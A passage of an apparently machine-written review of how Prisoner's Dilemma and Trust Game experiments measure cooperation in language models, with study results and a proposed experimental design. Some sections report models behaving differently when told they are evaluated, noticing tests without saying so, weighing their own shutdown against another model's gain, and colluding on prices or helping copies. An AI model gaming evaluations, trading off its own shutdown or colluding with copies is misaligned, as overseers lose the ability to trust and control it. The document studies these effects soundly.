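| **Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning** | 1.77 (3) | 9.57 (1) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning** | 1.77 (4) | 9.52 (2) |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.75 (5) | 9.06 (6) |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 1.70 (6) | 9.26 (3) |

The correlation between the six models' rankings in the two games is close to zero. Most of the differences between the models are small compared with the margins of error, so this is weaker evidence than a real reversal would be. The models may be too similar in these games to rank. Still, these results give a developer no reason to expect the winner of one game to win the other.

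*The Memory Curse* lists Gemma-3-12B among the models that cooperated steadily in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet its cooperation in the Trust Game collapsed when it could see a long record of past rounds. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout were also steady in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither was steady in all four games. One possible reason for the difference between games is that two copies of a model that both start by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma may never defect, which would leave no defections in even a long record. In the Trust Game, Gemma cooperated only about half the time even when it could see just two rounds, so its record contained many defections from the start.

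Trained behaviour can carry over between games better than untrained habits do. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning taken only from a public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, the model then cooperated almost all the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, neither of which was in this training. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning rather than their final action, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think further ahead or just to cooperate. A test in which forward-looking players ought to defect, such as a known last round, would show which.

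*COOPSHIFT* gave small models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability. Averaged over all versions, the models cooperated 61 per cent of the time in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 64 per cent otherwise. In the Trust Game, the figures were 74 and 75 per cent. The six larger models tested by Tewolde and colleagues cooperated about 10 per cent of the time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and 77 per cent in a repeated one, and their investment in the Trust Game rose by a similar amount. The two studies differ in many other ways, but in each of them the prospect of further rounds had much the same effect in both games, which was large for the larger models and almost absent for the small ones.

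## What can these games show about cooperative AI, and what can they not?

Matrix games are useful tests because researchers can calculate in advance what a selfish player should do. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, also note the large amount of human data and rules simple enough to put in a prompt. The games are also easy to run at scale. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models in 38 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game.

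Changing the units of the payoffs should not affect how a selfish player plays, yet Han and colleagues found that it changed how models played. A new story or persona could reasonably change how a model plays, so it is harder to say how much change is too much.

These experiments are better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. For example, if a model plays differently when the same payoffs are stated in different units, it is not responding only to incentives. Even a model that passes this test may play differently with another opponent or wording.

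### Models have read about the games

Textbooks and papers describe the Prisoner's Dilemma at length, so a model may repeat what it has read instead of working out what to do. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes this objection to an experiment in which two players each gain 100 points if they pick the same letter. The researchers who ran the experiment had argued that a model could not know the best answer in advance, because matching on either letter earns the same points. That defence does not work for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the literature identifies its dominant action.

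Neutral labels are the usual way to keep models from recognising the game, but they only partly work, because a model can infer its structure by comparing the four payoffs. Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to fall back on memorised scenarios, so they called the options A and B. One of their three models, Qwen, still played close to the Nash equilibrium. Affonso drew the labels at random from six pairs of letters and shuffled the order of the options, but GPT-5 Nano still justified one defection by calling it the dominant strategy.

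Unusual payoffs are a stronger remedy for memorisation. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had Llama play 320 single-round games with payoffs that the original human experiment had not covered. Llama mostly continued the pattern from the tested games, cooperating when the sucker's payoff was at least as high as the temptation. It cannot have memorised human results for these games, but it may have learned a general rule from its training text and applied it to new numbers.

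Models trained on much the same literature also play differently from one another, which Payne and Alloui-Cros count as evidence against memorisation. The differences show that the shared literature alone does not determine how a model plays. But later training could influence which remembered lesson a model applies, so models could play differently without reasoning their way to a strategy.

How much memorisation matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. A deployed agent has the same training as it had in the test, so a strategy it memorised is still part of its behaviour. But it may not use that strategy in a negotiation that doesn't look like a payoff matrix. Memorisation is a more serious problem for researchers who want a model to predict how people behave, because the model may only be repeating published results.

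### Points are not stakes

People in these experiments usually earn money. A model cannot, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that it is unclear what a model would want instead. Instructing the model to maximise points gives it a goal. This tests a useful skill, since companies will give their agents goals, but it shows little about what a model does without such an instruction.

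Affonso's prompts give the rules and the history and ask for a choice, but do not tell the model to maximise points. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 57 per cent of ten-round games, although the prompt stated the number of rounds. People typically cooperate in the last round 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro opened with cooperation in 87 per cent of games but never cooperated in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may not be applying backward induction here.

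Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to separate such motives. A model starts with some credits, pays 10 credits per round for computing, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between work packages that give different amounts of credit to itself and another model. In the baseline version, the other model is not told about the choice. In a second version, future partners can see the choice, so generosity could benefit the model later.

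GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous with credits when its choices were public, which suggests a strategic motive. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. It already valued credits for nearly every other model as highly as its own in the baseline, so its generosity does not seem to depend on a future reward.

In a third version, the researchers told the models that they were in an evaluation measuring success by average credits. GPT-5.6 Sol then became much less willing to give up credits. This does not show that its earlier generosity was insincere, because the researchers had now told it what counted as success.

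The researchers also used tasks as rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol gives up some credits to do data annotation instead of tutoring, so it appears to prefer annotation. Giving another model a preferred task is better evidence of concern than giving it credits, because credits could be useful later. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed to give up the task nearly half the time when the prompt called the other model its own "continuation", and less often otherwise.

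In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol could accept its own shutdown so that the other model would receive 10,000 extra credits. It often accepted when the other model was called a "continuation" but almost never when it was called a "fork", although the prompt described both as exact duplicates of its context. Perrault and Wilder see this as concern for agents that seem close to the model, but it also shows how much one word can change the result.

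A model may also behave as it thinks the testers want. In the baseline version, GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19 per cent of its answers and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4 of 400 answers across all versions, including the one described as an evaluation, so a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it.

### A cooperation rate is not a trait

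Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's tests, at 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest, at 1.5 per cent. Affonso describes such differences as "strategic personalities", but a model's cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always opened with cooperation, then cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Over ten rounds at those rates, it would cooperate about 94 per cent of the time against a program that always cooperates and about 14 per cent against one that always defects.

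The nine frontier models in the study played only against fixed programs, once per combination of game and program. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played against one another, so differences in opponents could explain part of the gap in cooperation between the two groups. But they cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, because it cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

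Separate rates for each situation are more informative, but they can differ between studies. Pal and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, and so did Affonso. The table shows how often the model cooperated after each action by its opponent. The rates for Pal and colleagues are averages that give equal weight to each situation they tested.

| | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Pal and colleagues** | 99% | 41% |
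| **Affonso** | 14% | 22% |

In the first study, Llama looks like a forgiving partner, and in the second it cooperates slightly more with opponents who have just defected. Pal and colleagues used one matrix, showed only the previous round and chose settings that made the answers nearly deterministic. Affonso pooled several cooperation games, showed the full history, said which round would be the last and allowed more randomness. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ. Neither result would justify calling Llama cooperative or uncooperative in general.

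Results may not carry over to a new version of a model either. Affonso found that cooperation rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so the decline may partly reflect model size.

Tests using the two games lag behind the models in use. The newest large models Affonso tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones have since appeared. Han and colleagues tested the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Perrault and Wilder tested the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but in their credit experiment, not in either game.

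Human behaviour in economic games also depends on the game's design. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people are less generous in the dictator game when they can take money as well as give it. A generous choice in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence of a generous character in either people or models.

### Trust games and other measures of trust

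If trust were a single disposition, different ways of measuring it should agree. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* tested this in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It used three measures:

- a psychological questionnaire with 18 questions about trust in a partner
- 36 investment prompts
- a persuasion test, which counted how often an argument from the partner changed the model's answer to a contested question.

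Before each measurement, the researchers tried to build trust between two copies of a model. They let the copies make small talk, inserted a prewritten friendly conversation, or described an existing relationship in the instructions. They tested about two dozen variants of these methods and compared their effects on the scores.

Variants that raised scores on one part of the questionnaire tended to raise scores on the others, and the same was true within the investment prompts and the persuasion tests. But correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. For example, small talk combined with a description of a trusting relationship made the models easiest to persuade but scored lowest on investment.

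These correlations compare ways of building trust, averaged over three models, so they do not show whether models that invest more are also harder to persuade. The scores also measure change from each model's starting point, and a model that already invests a lot has little room to improve. One model started at 79 per cent when the budget was small.

A model's response to persuasion and its investment choices may reflect different abilities or weaknesses, so there is no reason to treat either as the correct measure of trust. The persuasive arguments were the same with and without small talk, so a model that changed its answer more often after small talk believed the speaker more readily without better evidence. An investment game would not reveal this vulnerability. Social scientists disagree about how closely people's questionnaire answers match their behavior in trust games.

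### From a matrix to real work

Deployed agents have to communicate, often with several parties, without being given a payoff matrix. Two simulated environments resemble these conditions more closely than a matrix game does.

In GovSim, several agents share a fishery. As *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the agents decide at the same time how much to catch, talk freely, and then fish again, for up to 12 simulated months or until the fish stock collapses. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original GovSim study found that only a small fraction of models kept the stock going, and that the others failed mostly because they did not think through the long-term effects of their catch. A Prisoner's Dilemma prompt makes this reasoning easier by stating the result of each choice.

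Concordia is an environment in which a language model acts as a game master and describes what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest with five kinds of scenario, including haggling and collective action by workers. Contestants built agents around a language model without knowing the final scenarios or partners. In some scenarios, copies of an agent formed the majority, and in others a single copy had to fit into an unfamiliar group.

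Some of these agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Players in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma have no way to persuade each other and can enforce a norm only by defecting, so a high score in that game cannot show that a model has these skills.

No published study seems to have tested whether results in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Trust Game predict how a model behaves in GovSim or Concordia. The closest test is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). The researchers ran 41 open-weight models in six group games, then had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. The models' behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the reports, even after controlling for factors such as general ability. The games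 took far less time and computing than the team task, so they could serve as a quick first screening.

One of the two results that Kumar and colleagues highlight is that models that chose high effort in a group game wrote more accurate reports. The game poses a different problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of ten players chooses an effort between 0 and 10 and receives twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 20 − 10 = 10 points. A player who drops to 9 earns 18 − 9 = 9, so choosing less than everyone else lowers a player's own score. The risk is that another player will choose a low number.

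This is more like the investor's decision in the Trust Game, which also depends on a prediction about others, than a choice between cooperation and temptation. The members of the science teams also shared a goal. The study is good evidence that some games can predict teamwork, but it leaves open whether the Prisoner's Dilemma can predict how agents with conflicting goals will behave. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to frontier models.

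Deployed agents may also be able to make enforceable agreements. Contracts produced the most cooperation overall in the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, while agents have to interpret a record of past behaviour. A model that defects when given only the payoff matrix might therefore cooperate reliably under a contract.

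### When cooperation harms others

Two competing sellers can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both keep prices high, each earns 3. If both cut prices, each earns 1, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 5. Cooperating here means forming a cartel. The sellers earn 4 more points in total with high prices than with low ones, but if customers lose 6, the group as a whole loses 2. The matrix leaves out the customers, so a perfect cooperation score would not reflect their loss.

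*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) cites earlier work in which language model agents colluded on prices. Perrault and Wilder discuss a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of the OpenAI agents involved appeared to sacrifice their own chances of completing a task in order to help the group. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether they valued the group's success in itself or expected it to serve their own goals.

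An agent that helps copies of itself only because they share its goals should stop when their goals conflict, while one that cares about the group may continue. This difference matters for preventing unwanted cooperation between copies, but the payoff matrix game can't reveal it because both agents cooperate there.

Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it. Repetition, reputation and contracts can make cooperation rational even for agents that don't care about others, and they could stabilise a cartel in the same way. Adding an outsider's losses to a matrix game is easy and would show whether a model takes them into account.

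### Can models stand in for people?

Some researchers want to use models as cheap substitutes for human participants. Whether models can fill that role is a separate question from whether they make good agents, because a substitute has to reproduce people's mistakes and the variation among them, while a good agent may need to avoid those mistakes.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues make the best case for substituting language models for human participants. They recreated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single-round games. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection earned each 5. The other two payoffs varied, which produced 121 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and games where cooperation is the dominant action.

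The table compares the average cooperation rates and how closely each set of results followed the human pattern across the 121 games. The typical gap is the root mean square difference between the cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 48% | | |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 40% | 0.89 | 18 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 57% | 0.79 | 25 |
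| **Mistral 7B** | 72% | 0.70 | 30 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 50% | 0.78 | 31 |

Llama's choices were closer to human play than the equilibrium was, but this result depended on how the researchers set up the test. When Llama answered with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. They resembled human play only after the researchers had it reason at length and used a second model to reject answers with errors. The researchers also revised the prompt repeatedly until the models gave plausible answers. Picking the best match from three models may also make the fit look better than it would on new data.

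The 320 new games provide a fairer test. The researchers registered Llama's predictions in advance, and an experiment with people could now check them.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests five small open models and reaches a more negative conclusion. The models played 100 rounds, either with a fixed partner or with changing partners. The table shows how often people and three of the models cooperated.

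| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56% | 29% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemma 7B** | 93% | 88% |
| **Phi Mini** | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when partners changed, since they had no lasting relationship to protect. None of the models showed a drop of similar size, and Phi and Llama cooperated more.

The two studies used the same versions of Qwen and Llama. Qwen played close to the equilibrium in the first and cooperated in every round of the second. The second study required one-letter answers, a method that had produced almost random choices from Llama in the first. It also called cooperation "Blue" and listed it first every time, so Qwen may have been choosing the first option or the letter B. Randomly switching the labels would have tested this. The second study therefore shows that this setup fails to reproduce human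 play, but not that the models cannot do so.

Broader comparisons also give reason to check models against people before using them as substitutes. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, and each found at least one difference. The differences are not all in the same direction, so a single correction would not fix them. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six models used some of the same rules of thumb as people but applied them more rigidly.

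### A study that would answer most of the objections

A better study could start with three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that use unfamiliar numbers. The second raises only the temptation payoff, and the third lowers only the sucker's payoff. The table gives the thresholds for a selfish player, with the belief threshold calculated at a continuation probability of 0.8.

| Version | T, R, P, S | Critical δ | Belief threshold |
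|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | 23, 21, 17, 15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| **More greed** | 26, 21, 17, 15 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| **More fear** | 23, 21, 17, 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each version also has a copy with every payoff multiplied by 10, which should not change the model's choices. The prompt states a continuation probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.2, a selfish player should defect in all three versions. Half the prompts include an instruction to maximise points and half state no goal, which separates the model's competence from its default behaviour.

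Every model plays against four fixed programs (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect), a copy of itself and a model from another developer. The prompt reveals the program's rule only in games against grim trigger. In those games the model has no reason to fear exploitation, so "more fear" should not reduce its cooperation. If it does, the model is reacting to the low number in the payoff matrix rather than to the risk of receiving it.

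Twenty wordings, with labels and option order randomized, guard against results that depend on one prompt. The model answers questions about the payoffs in every wording, and the researchers report the failures instead of dropping those games. The three versions, two scales, two probabilities, two goal conditions, six opponents and twenty wordings make 2,880 games per model. The games average 3.1 rounds, so each model makes about 9,000 decisions, close to the 8,586 per model that Tewolde and colleagues collected.

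The Trust Game needs separate tests for the two roles. As investor, the model plays against a program that always returns 40 per cent of what it receives, and the prompt includes this rule. A selfish investor should send nothing at a multiplier of 2 and everything at 3. A dictator game with the same multipliers controls for generosity.

As trustee, the model faces a program that permanently stops investing once it gets back less than 40 per cent. A selfish trustee should return exactly 40 per cent when δ is 0.8 and nothing when it is 0.2. The researchers make the rescaled copies by multiplying all amounts by 10 while keeping the same number of options. The trustee also plays against live investors, because playing against a program cannot test whether the model earns another model's trust.

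An extra condition tests for collusion. In the base version, mutual cooperation gives the two players 8 more points in total than mutual defection. The extra condition adds a bystander who loses 12 points whenever both players cooperate. When the prompt states no goal, a model that takes outsiders' losses into account should cooperate less than in the base version.

Finally, the researchers would register which game results should predict the models' conduct in GovSim or a similar task with conflicting interests, and then run the same models on that task. This step needs many models, because a correlation across only six must exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5 per cent level. With 41 models, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the threshold falls to about 0.31.
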